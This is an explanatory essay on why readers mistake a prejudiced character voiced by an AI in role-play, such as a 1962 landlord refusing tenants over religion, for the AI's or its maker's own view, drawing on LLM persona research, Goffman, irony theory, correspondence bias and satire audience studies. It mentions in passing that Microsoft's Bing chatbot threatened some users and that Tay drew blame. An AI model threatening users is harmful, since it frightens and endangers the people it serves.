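# When an AI Voices a Bigoted or Mistaken Character and Users Take It as Endorsement

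## What it means for an AI to speak as a character

In role-play, an AI speaks as someone other than its usual self because a user or the business running the product asked it to. Novelists use role-play to try out dialogue, game studios use it to give lines to shopkeepers and villains, and history teachers use it to stage interviews with historical figures. Companion apps sell conversation with a character as their product. Some of these characters are prejudiced or wrong about the world, as people in novels and in history often are. Readers may mistake a character's lines for the opinion of the AI or the company that built it, or for the message of the story.

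Suppose a user is writing a novel set in an American city in 1962. She asks an AI to play a landlord who refuses tenants because of their religion, and to explain his reasons. The AI replies in the first person as the landlord, who claims that families of that faith fall behind on the rent, that his other tenants would move out, that the law leaves the choice to him, and that a man may decide who lives under his own roof. He is courteous, uses no slurs, and thinks he is reasonable, so the reply gives the novelist the bigoted character she asked for.

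### How the model produces the landlord

The AI here is a large language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes such a model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. To turn this into a conversation, the product's developer puts a preamble before the user's text. The preamble, which the user normally never sees, sets the scene and describes the part the AI is to play.

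The model works from a single text containing the preamble, the novelist's request and whatever she and the landlord have said so far. A likely continuation is something such a landlord would say, because the training text includes many novels, biographies and newspaper articles in which people like him talk. The model can produce his lines without determining whether he is right.

Shanahan and his co-authors compare the result to improvised theatre. An actor in a scripted play has studied the part, whereas the model starts with a range of possible landlords and narrows it with each line. If the novelist mentions the landlord's late wife, the landlord is a widower from then on. Users therefore steer the role, and Shanahan and his co-authors note that they can do so "deliberately or unwittingly". They were writing a few months after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some users and declared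 its love for others, and they wanted to explain such episodes without assuming that a hidden personality had broken out. They concluded that the model has no true voice beneath its roles and that "it is role-play all the way down". They meant this of base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and said it was unclear how further training affects this account.

Commercial products have all had that further training. Developers reward helpful and accurate replies until one voice becomes the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call this voice the Assistant and argue that it is also a character, refined by training from the many the model could already play. A shorter version for general readers, *The persona selection model* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose beliefs people can sensibly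 discuss although he never existed. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this account. It mapped the internal activity that goes with different character types and found that the main dimension of difference was how far the model was operating as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether later training also gives a model goals that belong to no character. Still, their account gives "the AI's own view" a usable meaning, which is what the Assistant asserts when nobody has asked it to be someone else.

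A model playing a character in a chat keeps part of its usual Assistant persona. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied a small Google model using sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They compared its default voice with four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. The assigned characters kept a core of the features associated with the Assistant, while the story characters lacked it. A landlord who says "I" in a chat may therefore be closer to the Assistant, inside the model, than a landlord in a narrated story, even if the two speak the same lines. This inference goes well beyond the data, which come from small models and include no character with an objectionable opinion. Danilov and colleagues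 also found that the default voice became theatrical and immersed when users expressed strong emotion, so a model can move towards playing a character without anyone asking it to.

The model's habits also affect what a character does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, froze 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters onward from there. They treat the probability of an action as the product of two weights:

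$$P(a) \propto q(a) \times w(a)$$

$q(a)$ stands for how strongly the character calls for action $a$ at that point in the story, and $w(a)$ for how willing the model is to produce that action whichever character it is playing. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues took 3,846 moments of choice, removed the character's personality and goals while keeping his name, location and memories, and looked at what the model did. On about three choices in four, the model's default already fell within what the character's description allowed. Where they differed, the model was more cautious, and on one choice in six it held back where the character would have pushed ahead. A model playing a landlord, for example, might hesitate at the door when the novelist wanted him to shut it. But the study coded actions, and a model could be cautious about what a character does while fully expressing what he thinks.

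A model that speaks as the landlord may not come to believe what the landlord says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its statements but did little to change what it internally represented as true.

### Who might stand behind the words

Five parties could in principle own the landlord's opinion: the landlord, the novelist, the model, the operator and the developer.

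Within the novel, the opinion is the landlord's, but philosophers disagree about whether there is anyone there to hold it. Jonathan Birch regards such characters as illusions that users project onto the conversation, because each turn is a separate processing event and different data centres may handle successive turns. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that a character instead arises from the interaction between user and model, as each anticipates the other, much as two people playing Dungeons & Dragons sustain a queen and her bard between them. They think it at least plausible that such a character has beliefs of its own. The opinion is not the model's on either view. If Birch is right, there is no landlord to hold it, and if Keeling and Street are right, it belongs to a landlord who is distinct from the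 model.

The novelist asked for the speech and supplied the setting, which makes her something like its author, and authors do not generally share their villains' views. The model, in its usual voice as the Assistant, is the party that a casual reader is most likely to have in mind when saying that "the AI" is prejudiced. Behind the model stands its developer, the company that trained it. And between the developer and the user there is often an operator, a business or person who builds a product on the model and may have fixed the character in advance. A game studio that ships the landlord as part of a detective game is an operator. (OpenAI's documents call this party the "developer", which invites confusion.)

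Users often cannot see how an operator has set up an AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, tells Claude to assume that the user may be unable to read the operator's instructions. It gives the example of "Aria from TechCorp", a persona that an operator may put in front of customers without revealing whose model it runs on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise notes that users may be unaware of the messages that operators and OpenAI add to a conversation. OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*, most recently in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

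Some platforms involve even more people. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Character.AI, where people can design characters and share them, so a user arguing with the landlord may not know the person who wrote him. The study cites scholars who divide responsibility for a chatbot's unexpected output among users, the company and developers. It also notes that in notorious cases such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, public discussion sometimes shifted the blame from the company to the chatbot, as if it were an unruly agent.

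Ordinary users do not agree on this either. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' apologies for their mistakes, about 31% of participants thought the humans behind the AI, both developers and users, were in control. Others saw the chatbot as a program that cannot act, or as something that could improve over time. The participants were not judging a fictional character, but people who are unsure who is responsible for a chatbot's factual errors are unlikely to be surer who is responsible for what it says when it plays a landlord.

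### Three misreadings and a change of attitude

A sincere assertion is a statement that the speaker presents as true and as their own view. A performative assertion is a statement that speaker and listener both know is not the speaker's own view. Askell and colleagues count role-play at a user's request as performative. Marks and colleagues make a related point about training, which they compare to praising a child. A child praised for bullying becomes a bully, but a child praised for playing the bully in a school play becomes a good actor.

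Whether speech is performative depends on what both sides know. The landlord's speech is performative between the novelist and the AI because she wrote the request. But if she sends a friend the reply without the request, the friend sees a chatbot explaining in the first person why it would not rent to people of a certain faith. The words are the same, but they are no longer performative because the friend doesn't know that a character is speaking. The person who asked for a character is probably the least likely to misread him. Players of someone else's game and people who come across a screenshot have less context.

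Readers can misunderstand the landlord in several ways that are easy to confuse. The friend may conclude that the AI or its maker is prejudiced, or at least that the maker approves of what the landlord says. These are mistakes about the model and the company, and asking the AI about them out of character would help correct them.

Someone who reads the finished novel might make a different mistake. This reader knows perfectly well that a character is talking but thinks the book is on his side, perhaps because he gets the last word in the chapter and nobody answers him. Here the error concerns the story and its author, and asking the AI for its opinion would not touch it. In both cases the reader takes the landlord's view to have somebody's approval, and "reading as endorsement" covers the two together. (Sometimes, of course, the reader is right. There are novels that side with their bigots,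 and an operator could build a character in order to spread his opinions.)

A reader can also believe the landlord's factual claims without thinking that anyone endorses him. She may find him repellent and see plainly that the novel is critical of him, yet still come away believing that families of that faith were bad at paying rent. This happens easily in role-play because the character states accurate period detail and errors in the same voice. Marks and colleagues mention a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The reader can't tell from the line alone whether the author planned the mistake or didn't know better. The landlord's remark about the law is trickier because it was correct in many places in 1962 but would mislead a reader who took it as a guide to the present. No federal statute stopped private landlords in the United States from refusing tenants over their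 religion until the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

Whether a reader understands the scene is a separate question from whether it changes her attitude. She can know that the AI is playing a part, that the novel condemns the man and that his figures are invented, and still feel slightly more at ease with turning people away after an hour with him. She might equally feel more hostile to it. The friend with the screenshot has misread the scene badly, but he will probably just be angry at the AI company and think no differently of the tenants. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether the scene did harm by asking people if the AI meant it, nor can they conclude from a shift in attitudes that anybody misunderstood.

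### Why evidence from television comes into it

Few studies have asked people directly how they interpret a prejudiced character voiced by an AI. The closest case with a long record is satirical television, whose audiences researchers have questioned for about fifty years. Satire attacks a view or a person through ridicule, often by exaggerating or imitating the target, and it relies on the audience to notice. In deadpan satire the performer stays in character and gives no sign of joking, so the audience has to recognise the joke unaided. The novelist's landlord need not be satire, but his readers, like those viewers, have to work out who, if anyone, means the opinion being voiced. The pattern of who misreads and why may carry over to AI, but the percentages probably do not, because an AI differs from a television programme in three ways that affect the result.

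Unlike a bigot on television, an AI character can reply to objections. When the AI plays a landlord prejudiced against a faith and the user points out that his last tenants of that faith paid on time, the landlord will give a new reason that addresses the objection. That could make him more persuasive than any scripted character. But because the AI can reply, the user can also stop the scene and ask it what it thinks, which a television viewer can't do.

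The user also helps to write the scene. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analyzed posts by Character.AI users and found that their most common expectation, expressed in 5,166 posts, was that chatbots maintain the established context, including their own persona and the plot. When a chatbot became too passive, users expected to take over as authors and move the story along. People who do this know more about the scene's origin than a viewer can, which should make them less likely to read it as endorsement, though this helps less if they steered the character without noticing. Users also want the chatbot to stay in character, which is a reason against the most obvious safeguard, an AI that repeatedly breaks character to disown the person it is playing.

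Finally, the character often has no visible author. A television comedy has credits, a channel, actors the audience has seen in other parts, and usually another character who tells the bigot he is a fool. The landlord's lines appear in the same window and typeface as yesterday's recipe, and if an operator wrote his character, the user may never learn that the operator exists.

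## Theories of why listeners take a character's view for the speaker's

When the text doesn't show who wrote the landlord, readers still have to decide whose opinion he is voicing. Sociologists, linguists and psychologists have each explained how listeners decide this and where they go wrong. Most were writing about conversation, jokes and student essays rather than chatbots, so applying their theories to the landlord takes some inference. The theories also differ on which readers will misinterpret him.

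### Who utters, who composes, who is committed

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguishes several roles that the word "speaker" covers. The *animator* utters the words, the *author* chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the *principal* is the party whose position the words establish and who has to answer for it. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, give the example of a press secretary (animator) who reads out a statement that a speech writer (author) drafted on behalf of a head of state (principal). Speakers can also bring in a *figure*, a person whose voice they put on. In a story that Goodwin and Goodwin analyse, a boy called Chopper quotes Tony, with whom he is quarrelling, to make Tony look like a coward. Nobody listening thinks the cowardly words express Chopper's own outlook.

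People learn to follow this very early. Parents speak for dolls and teddy bears in front of children who can barely talk, and Goffman concluded that children learn to speak for others while they are still learning to speak. He also thought that listeners commonly take a bare statement as the speaker's own present belief or wish unless something indicates otherwise. If someone asks what the man at the door said and you answer "Shut the window", everybody understands that you are quoting him, although nothing in your words shows it. Without the question, they would hear an order. The novelist's friend, who has only a screenshot of the reply, is like someone who didn't hear the question.

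With an AI, all three roles are hard to pin down. The animator is the chat window, but if the novelist pastes the speech into an email, she is animating it too. Goffman's author selects both the sentiments and the wording, but here the novelist chose the sentiments and the model generated the wording, perhaps under an operator's instructions. The principal is the hardest to identify. The landlord is committed to what he says within the story, but there may be nobody outside it who is. A reader following the default will look for a real principal anyway, and the nearest candidates are the AI and the company that made it.

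When an AI plays a landlord, the character's manner of speaking encourages users to take his views for the AI's own. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) identifies features of AI text that lead readers to assume an agent behind it, including first-person pronouns, expressions of feeling and evaluative remarks. It proposes instructions that suppress them, so that a coding tool would write "The test fails" rather than "Unfortunately, the test fails". A coding tool can do without these features, but a landlord character can hardly do without saying "I" or judging people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that companies describe the human decisions behind a system instead of assigning responsibility to the technology. For the landlord, that would mean telling readers who asked for him and who set him up.

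If Goffman is right, people misread the landlord when they lack information about these roles, whatever they think of his opinions. The novelist should rarely make the mistake, and her friend should make it often. But Goffman named the roles and did less to explain how listeners assign them. He did not estimate how strong the default is or how much information it takes to override it. He used "footing" for the stance a speaker takes towards his own words and his listeners. Sidnell complains in *Reframing footing* that the term covers an "almost bewildering range of quite different phenomena", although he treats the split into animator, author and principal as the core of the idea.

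### Irony as echo and as pretence

If a novelist intends a landlord as satire, her readers have to recognize both that he is a character and that she is mocking him. Linguists have studied this problem on a smaller scale, in ironic remarks.

Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, describe a restaurant that Diana has recommended. The food turns out to be bad, and Nausicaa says to Richard, "The food is really succulent!" Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson would say that Nausicaa is echoing Diana's opinion to show how ridiculous she finds it. Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, argue instead that an ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience, and expects the real listener to see through the pretense. On this account, the speaker mocks both the person who would say such a thing and the people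 who would agree.

The two accounts are close enough that some scholars have thought them impossible to tell apart, as Wilson (2006) acknowledges in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, and others have combined them. But they differ in what the landlord's readers must recognise. To catch an echo, a reader must recognise "a man may decide who lives under his own roof" as something that real landlords used to say, so someone who has never come across the argument will miss it. To see through a pretence, a reader only has to notice that someone is playing a landlord. Pretence therefore fits ordinary role-play better, since a serious novel may contain no mockery to detect.

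Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, found experimental support for the importance of an echo. They reasoned that if irony repeats an earlier thought, people should notice the irony more easily when that thought is available. In one of their stories, a woman who has found her way says "We are definitely lost!" Readers were more likely to take this as ironic if she had said earlier that they were getting lost. By this reasoning, readers would more easily recognise what the landlord is repeating if a real newspaper editorial made his argument earlier in the chapter.

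Mazzarella and Pouscoulous argue that understanding irony draws on the checks people use to protect themselves from misinformation. Listeners compare the statement with what they know and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. They also have to infer that the speaker has made the same checks and rejected the idea. Children acquire these abilities gradually. They tend to take irony for a mistake at first and for a lie when older, and some studies found that they could not reliably tell it from deception until about age 13.

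An adult reading a chatbot's reply can reach the same wrong answers. It is especially natural to conclude that the AI has made a mistake, because chatbots do make mistakes. It is harder to credit the chatbot with a judgement of its own. A reader who thinks that a language model only predicts text has little reason to think it despises the landlord. If he is consistent, he won't think it agrees with the landlord either, but he may still suspect that the company does. He could also attribute the contempt to the novelist, if he knows there is one.

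Listeners also rely on tone of voice, facial expression and what they know about the speaker to judge whether a remark is sincere. In one experiment that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe, people found the same remarks more sarcastic when they came from someone in an occupation known for irony, such as a comedian, than from an English professor. A written reply has no tone of voice or facial expression, and an AI that mostly gives earnest help is not known for irony. Readers can still notice that a statement clashes with the facts, but not if they agree with the landlord.

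Writers are likely to overestimate how obvious it is to readers that a character's views are not the speaker's. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) recounts a study by Boaz Keysar in which Linda, who hated a restaurant that Ely recommended, leaves him a note calling it "marvelous". Participants who knew about the bad meal recognized the sarcasm and expected Ely to recognize it too, although he didn't know she had disliked the restaurant. A novelist who forwards the landlord's speech to a friend without explanation could easily make the same mistake, expecting the friend to know that the views are the landlord's.

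Both accounts of irony predict that people will understand the landlord if they recognise the echo or the pretence, and misread him if they don't. But the accounts were developed for short remarks by a speaker who has an attitude to convey, while an AI may voice a landlord for an hour on behalf of someone whose attitude is never stated. They also do little to explain why a reader who clearly sees the pretence might still half suspect that the speaker means it.

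### Inferring a belief first and correcting it afterwards

Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer that people believe what they say even when they were told to say it. Gilbert and Malone divide the judgement into steps. An observer takes in the situation, forms an expectation of what people do in it, perceives what this person does, and compares that with the expectation. Behaviour that only meets the demands of the situation reveals nothing about the person, so the observer should draw no conclusion from it. In scores of experiments observers drew one anyway, for example by assuming that students held opinions a debate coach had assigned them.

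Any of the steps can fail. The friend with the screenshot never learns about the novelist's request, so he cannot allow for it. Another reader may know about the request but assume that an unprejudiced AI would have refused it. Knowing about the request can even make a reader more likely to blame the AI. A reader warned to expect a bigot may find the landlord's polite sentences nastier than they are, and decide that they are too nasty for the request to explain. Gilbert and Malone cite a similar result with a silent film of a woman in an interview. Viewers told beforehand that she was discussing sex saw more anxiety in her behaviour and judged her a more anxious person, while viewers told afterwards made allowances for the topic.

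A reader can understand the situation a speaker is in and still fail to allow for it. Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull proposed that people first infer a trait, with little effort, and then correct for the situation, which takes attention. They showed people a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving the topics she had been asked to discuss. Viewers who could concentrate on the video made allowances for her nervousness when the topic was her sexual fantasies rather than her hobbies. Viewers who had to rehearse a set of words while watching did not, even when those words were the discussion topics that explained why she was nervous.

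If this theory is right, most people should attribute at least some of the landlord's opinion to the AI, and distracted readers should do so more than attentive ones. Even the novelist could make this mistake if she is absorbed in the scene. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022) reports a stronger bias towards a robot than towards a human. More hopefully, *Correspondence Bias: Measurement, Consequences, and Correction* reports that making information about the situation easier to process improved the judgements of the people most prone to the bias.

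The observer's purpose also matters. Krull found that people who wanted to understand a situation, rather than the person in it, drew their first conclusions about the situation and then corrected for the person. A student who interviews an AI playing a landlord to learn what 1962 was like may therefore not attribute the landlord's views to the AI. If she is in a hurry, she could instead mistake one man's prejudice for a fair picture of the period.

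Some psychologists doubt that correspondence bias is a bias. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, object that instructions rarely settle what a person will do, so the fact that someone complied is evidence about him. They model the probability $a$ that a person performs an action as

$$\log \frac{a}{1-a} = s + d$$

where $s$ is the push from the situation and $d$ is the person's own inclination. Suppose a speech like the landlord's could have come from either of two writers. One leans towards his view ($d = 1$), the other leans equally against it ($d = -1$), and before reading it we think them equally likely to be the source. The equation then gives the following results:

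| Push from the request | Sympathiser writes the speech | Opponent writes the speech | How sure a reader should be that it was the sympathiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($s = 0$) | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Moderate ($s = 1.5$) | 92% | 62% | 60% |
| Very strong ($s = 5$) | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |

Readers can reasonably keep a slight suspicion that a writer believes a speech written under moderate pressure, but a speech written under very strong pressure is almost worthless as evidence of the writer's views. What readers should conclude about an AI therefore depends on how reliably it plays the characters people request. If it plays nearly all of them, playing a bigoted landlord is no sign that it sympathizes with the landlord's views. If readers believe it refuses whatever its maker dislikes, they have some reason to think the maker approves of the landlord. An AI that turns down many bigoted characters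 could therefore make the ones it does play look endorsed.

Both sides can cite a study by Steven Sherman, who asked students about writing an essay against their own opinions. Walker and colleagues stress that fewer than 70% complied when instructed, so the instruction left room for choice. Gilbert and Malone stress that nearly three quarters of the students asked to predict their own behaviour said they would refuse. Walker and colleagues seem right that people have some choice, but people also seem to underestimate how readily they would comply. Gilbert and Malone warn that anyone who judges what is typical by their own imagined response will therefore misjudge other people too.

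The rational account probably explains part of the effect but not all of it. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three studies in which participants had full information about the situation and its effect on behaviour. The bias persisted even when participants could have avoided it with a simple subtraction, so there was little reason for doubt about compliance. It also appeared in judgements of inanimate objects, so readers might make the error without thinking of an AI as a person.

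### Filling in the missing intention

Correspondence bias should affect readers whatever they think of the landlord's opinion, whereas selective perception depends mainly on what they think of it. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) set out the theory for deadpan comedy in *The Irony of Satire*. When a message is ambiguous and there are no outside cues to its meaning, people rely on what they already think and favour the reading that suits them and their political side.

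Listeners may favor the interpretation that suits them without noticing. LaMarre and colleagues draw on experiments by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning, who showed people a shape that could be read as either the letter B or the number 13, with a reward attached to one of the two. People tended to see whichever one benefited them and were not aware of any bias.

Deadpan satire is easy to take as sincere because it removes the cues outside the words themselves that show the speaker is joking. The American comedian Jon Stewart commented on his own jokes, stepped in and out of character and laughed at himself. Stephen Colbert, who played a conservative pundit, seldom did any of this. He once suggested in an interview that melting ice might finally make Greenland green, and LaMarre and colleagues note that the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh had made a similar argument in earnest. A viewer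 could not tell from the sentence alone which of them was joking. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that Colbert meant what he said, and an earlier study of Archie Bunker, a bigoted sitcom character, found that viewers who shared his politics tended to approve of him.

The novelist's landlord is ambiguous in the same way, because he is courteous and no other character challenges him. A reader who believes that owners should choose their tenants can take his calm as a sign of the author's respect, while a reader who finds him appalling can take it as the most damning thing about him. Readers who sympathize with the landlord should therefore be the ones who misread the novel as endorsing his view.

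An AI complicates the prediction because its readers have attitudes towards AI companies as well as towards tenants. Someone who distrusts the company has a motive to treat the landlord's speech as the AI's real opinion, and may well loathe the landlord. So the people who misread the AI could be the opposite group from those who misread the story. The theory has no rule for which attitude has more influence, so it can fit almost any result unless researchers specify the relevant attitude in advance.

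Readers may also make this mistake without any motive for it. Gilbert and Malone describe a study in which Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to walk around wearing a signboard. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most people would make the same choice they had. Similarly, a reader who finds the landlord's view normal may expect a novelist to share it because he expects most people to. Surveys that find more misreading among sympathisers cannot by themselves distinguish the effect of this expectation from wishful reading.

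### Where the predictions conflict

Correspondence bias and selective perception could both contribute. Readers might tend to attribute the landlord's view to the AI, and do so more if they had a motive to. Researchers could separate the two by recording people's attitudes to the landlord's opinion and to AI companies, then showing some of them the speech alone and others the speech with the request that prompted it. Correspondence bias would be favoured if people made the error to a similar degree whatever their attitudes. If the error varied with attitude, and shrank when the request removed the ambiguity, that would favour selective perception.

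The conflict between pretence theory and correspondence bias is sharper. If pretence theory is right, knowing that the landlord is an act should be enough to keep a reader from taking his views for the AI's. Yet the viewers who memorised the discussion topics also had the information they needed, and it didn't help them. A defender of pretence theory could answer that nobody in that video was pretending, and that a student who writes an assigned essay isn't inviting the reader to treat it as an act. The novelist and the AI set up the landlord together, which is a good reason to expect the novelist to do better than the participants in those experiments. This defence is weaker for her friend, who learns about the request afterwards and took no part in the pretence.

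The theories also recommend different cues:

| Theory | Who misreads the landlord | Which cue should help |
|---|---|---|
| Goffman's roles | People who can't see who composed the words or whose position they express | Saying who requested the character and who set him up |
| Irony as echo | People who don't recognise the opinion he repeats, or miss the contempt for it | Showing the original opinion before he voices it |
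| Irony as pretence | People who don't notice the act | A clear sign of performance, such as a remark out of character |
| Correspondence bias | Most people, and more of them when distracted | Placing the request beside the speech, in a form that takes little effort to use |
| Selective perception | People whose existing attitudes favour reading it as endorsement | A plain statement of the author's or the AI's own position |

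## Surveys of how audiences read bigoted characters in satire

Selective perception is the easiest of these theories to test with a survey. Researchers can ask people how they interpret a satirical bigot, measure their attitudes towards the groups he insults, and see whether people who share his prejudices read him differently from everyone else. They have done this since the 1940s, first with newspaper cartoons and later with television comedies. Satire suits these surveys because its makers usually have a known target, so researchers can tell when someone has misread it. That is harder with the landlord, because his novelist may have no single message.

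### Mr Biggott

In 1945 the American Jewish Committee, which was campaigning against antisemitism and racism, commissioned nine cartoons from Carl Rose, an artist for *The New Yorker*. Their main character was Mr Biggott, an elderly man in a good suit with a cobweb on his head. He voiced his prejudices, often about fellow citizens who were fighting for the Allies or wanted to. The committee sent the cartoons to more than 80 newspapers, hoping readers would see at once how badly such prejudice suited a country at war with fascism.

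Many readers missed the point. In 1947, Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda, two researchers at the committee, offered an explanation that they called the evasion of propaganda. *The Bureau of Applied Social Research and Comics Studies in the 1940s* (Giner-Monfort, 2024) describes how a prejudiced reader first understands the cartoon and recognises the prejudice in it, then finds a way to separate himself from Mr Biggott and loses that understanding in the process. *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (Johnson, 1976) reports that some readers did this by dismissing the message and others by changing the frame of reference.

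LaMarre and colleagues describe a different process, in which people see what suits them from the start and never notice an alternative. If Cooper and Jahoda were right, a reader of the novel might briefly recognise his own opinion in the landlord, feel uncomfortable, and decide that the man is a relic of 1962 who has nothing to do with him. Mr Biggott's appearance may have made it easier for readers to dissociate themselves from him. Patricia Kendall and Katherine Wolf, who studied the cartoons at Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research, thought his gloves and cane marked him as belonging to a particular class, which could have affected how working-class readers saw him.

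Kendall and Wolf analysed interviews, each one to three hours long, in which 160 white, non-Jewish, working-class men in New York discussed three of the Mr Biggott cartoons. About 31% of the men misunderstood the message completely. Another 33% gave what the researchers called a boomerang interpretation, seeing Mr Biggott as part of a plan to stir up racial trouble and increase prejudice. Two in five of the men admitted to prejudices before the interviewer reached the main questions, and a further 27% showed signs of prejudice on other measures. Giner-Monfort reports that prejudiced readers were especially likely to detach themselves from the intended message.

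The boomerang readers recognized that Mr Biggott was a bigot but misjudged the people who published him. Of the readers in this research, they most resemble the novelist's friend with the screenshot, who blames the AI company for the landlord's speech.

The bureau also surveyed 692 women in Decatur, Illinois. Most disliked Mr Biggott. They called him cruel or narrow-minded, and about 62% said his views resembled Hitler's. Researchers scored each woman's understanding on four points: what kind of man he was, which public figures he resembled, whether he was prejudiced and what the artist was trying to do. Only 5% got all four right, and 32% got none. Women who had more education or who already opposed antisemitism understood the cartoons better. Age, religion, party and income made no difference.

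The 5% figure probably makes the women look more confused than they were. Kendall and Marion Strauss later compared the two studies and pointed out that some survey questions required knowledge of American fascists whom many respondents had never heard of, so a woman could lose a point for not following politics. The men in New York had an advantage because talking about the cartoons for an hour or more helped them work out the meaning. Estimates of how many people misread a character can vary a great deal with how researchers ask, and the same will be true of any estimate for AI.

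Kendall and Wolf advised the committee to make the satire more obvious and to tell longer stories than a single picture allowed. They also wanted a third figure in the cartoons to represent the tolerant side. An American sitcom included a figure like this opposite its bigot a quarter of a century later.

### Archie Bunker

*All in the Family* began on CBS in January 1971. Its central character, Archie Bunker, was a working-class man in Queens, New York, who used ethnic slurs and argued constantly with Mike, his liberal son-in-law. The producer, Norman Lear, had adapted the series from a BBC comedy, and West German television later made a version too. According to Von Hodenberg's *Television's Moment*, an average episode drew fifty million American viewers in 1974–75.

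Viewers of *All in the Family* had far more help recognising the satire than Mr Biggott's readers did. Porter's *Survey of Literature of "All in the Family"* quotes an announcement that CBS ran before the first episode, which said the programme would throw a "humorous spotlight" on people's prejudices to show how absurd they were. Mike contradicted Archie every week, and a studio audience laughed. The novelist Laura Hobson still objected that a bigot could not be lovable, and the sociologist Charles Moskos thought the show let bigots "get their views reinforced". In a CBS telephone poll in the weeks after the first episode, most viewers said they enjoyed the programme and took no offence, but the poll did not establish how they interpreted it.

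In 1974 the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published the best-known attempt to find out. Johnson describes their two samples. The first was 237 high-school students in a small Midwestern town, all of them white and two-thirds of them boys. The second came from Canadian voting records, from which Vidmar and Rokeach drew 168 adults at random and persuaded 130 to take part, about two-thirds of them women. Everyone answered eleven questions about the programme and six about their own prejudices. The New Republic gives as examples whether black and white children should go to school together and whether someone should force hippies to take a bath. Vidmar and Rokeach then split each sample at its midpoint into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced half, and compared the two. Some differences were statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance, in only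 one of the countries:

| Reaction more common in the more prejudiced half | American students | Canadian adults |
|---|---|---|
| Admired Archie rather than Mike | Significant | Significant |
| Thought Archie won in the end | Significant | Significant |
| Thought Archie made more sense than Mike | Significant | Not significant |
| Condoned Archie's ethnic slurs | Not significant | Significant |

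The two halves found the show about equally funny. Less prejudiced Canadian viewers were more likely to say that the programme was making fun of Archie, and more prejudiced American students watched it more often. According to The New Republic, 42% of all the students thought Archie usually won and 35% saw nothing wrong with his slurs.

Vidmar and Rokeach showed that prejudiced viewers leaned further towards Archie than other viewers did, but retellings have overstated their results. Longreads carries a summary in which most bigoted viewers failed to see the programme as satire, and Porter writes that the majority saw Archie as the winner, though the figure was 42%. Johnson reports that most viewers in every group, including the more prejudiced ones, thought Mike made more sense than Archie. Vidmar and Rokeach also split their sample at its midpoint, which would put half of any town in the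 "high prejudice" group, however tolerant the town was. Johnson notes that they offered no evidence that their six questions measured prejudice reliably.

The researchers also did not ask viewers directly what the programme meant. A viewer might say that Archie wins because he usually gets his way at home, while knowing that the writers are against him. Asking whether there is anything wrong with slurs shows the viewer's own opinion, not what she thinks Lear's was. Even admiration for Archie is hard to interpret, because someone could admire his other qualities and still think him a fool about race. Raney (1981), in *Normalization of the Bigot*, reports that viewers who liked Archie called him honest, hard-working and kind enough to let his daughter and son-in-law live with him.

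Stuart Surlin dealt with part of this problem in 1972 by asking about liking and agreement separately. He interviewed a random sample of 265 viewers in Athens, Georgia, and gave them a ten-item test of dogmatism based on Rokeach's theory that closed-minded people have trouble judging a message separately from its source. Dogmatic viewers tended to agree with the characters they liked, and they both liked Archie and agreed with him. Less dogmatic viewers could like Archie and disagree with him. If the same holds for fiction written with an AI, making the landlord charming would strongly affect whether some readers agree with him but have little effect on others.

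Surlin repeated the survey with Eugene Tate in Saskatoon, Canada. Tate and Surlin (1975) found that dogmatic Canadians sided with Archie, as dogmatic Americans had, although Canadians found the programme less realistic than Americans did. Viewers evidently did not need to find Archie realistic to agree with him. Surlin also argued that viewers who resembled Archie probably accepted his racist message. His data can't support that, because people who agreed with Archie when interviewed may have held the same views before they saw him.

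Raney reports that Surlin and Tate found that dogmatic viewers had more difficulty seeing the humour in Archie, whereas Vidmar and Rokeach found that more and less prejudiced viewers were equally amused. These results could both be correct, because dogmatism and prejudice are different traits. The disagreement matters because equal amusement is the main evidence that viewers who sympathise with a bigoted character notice the joke but mistake its target, rather than missing the joke.

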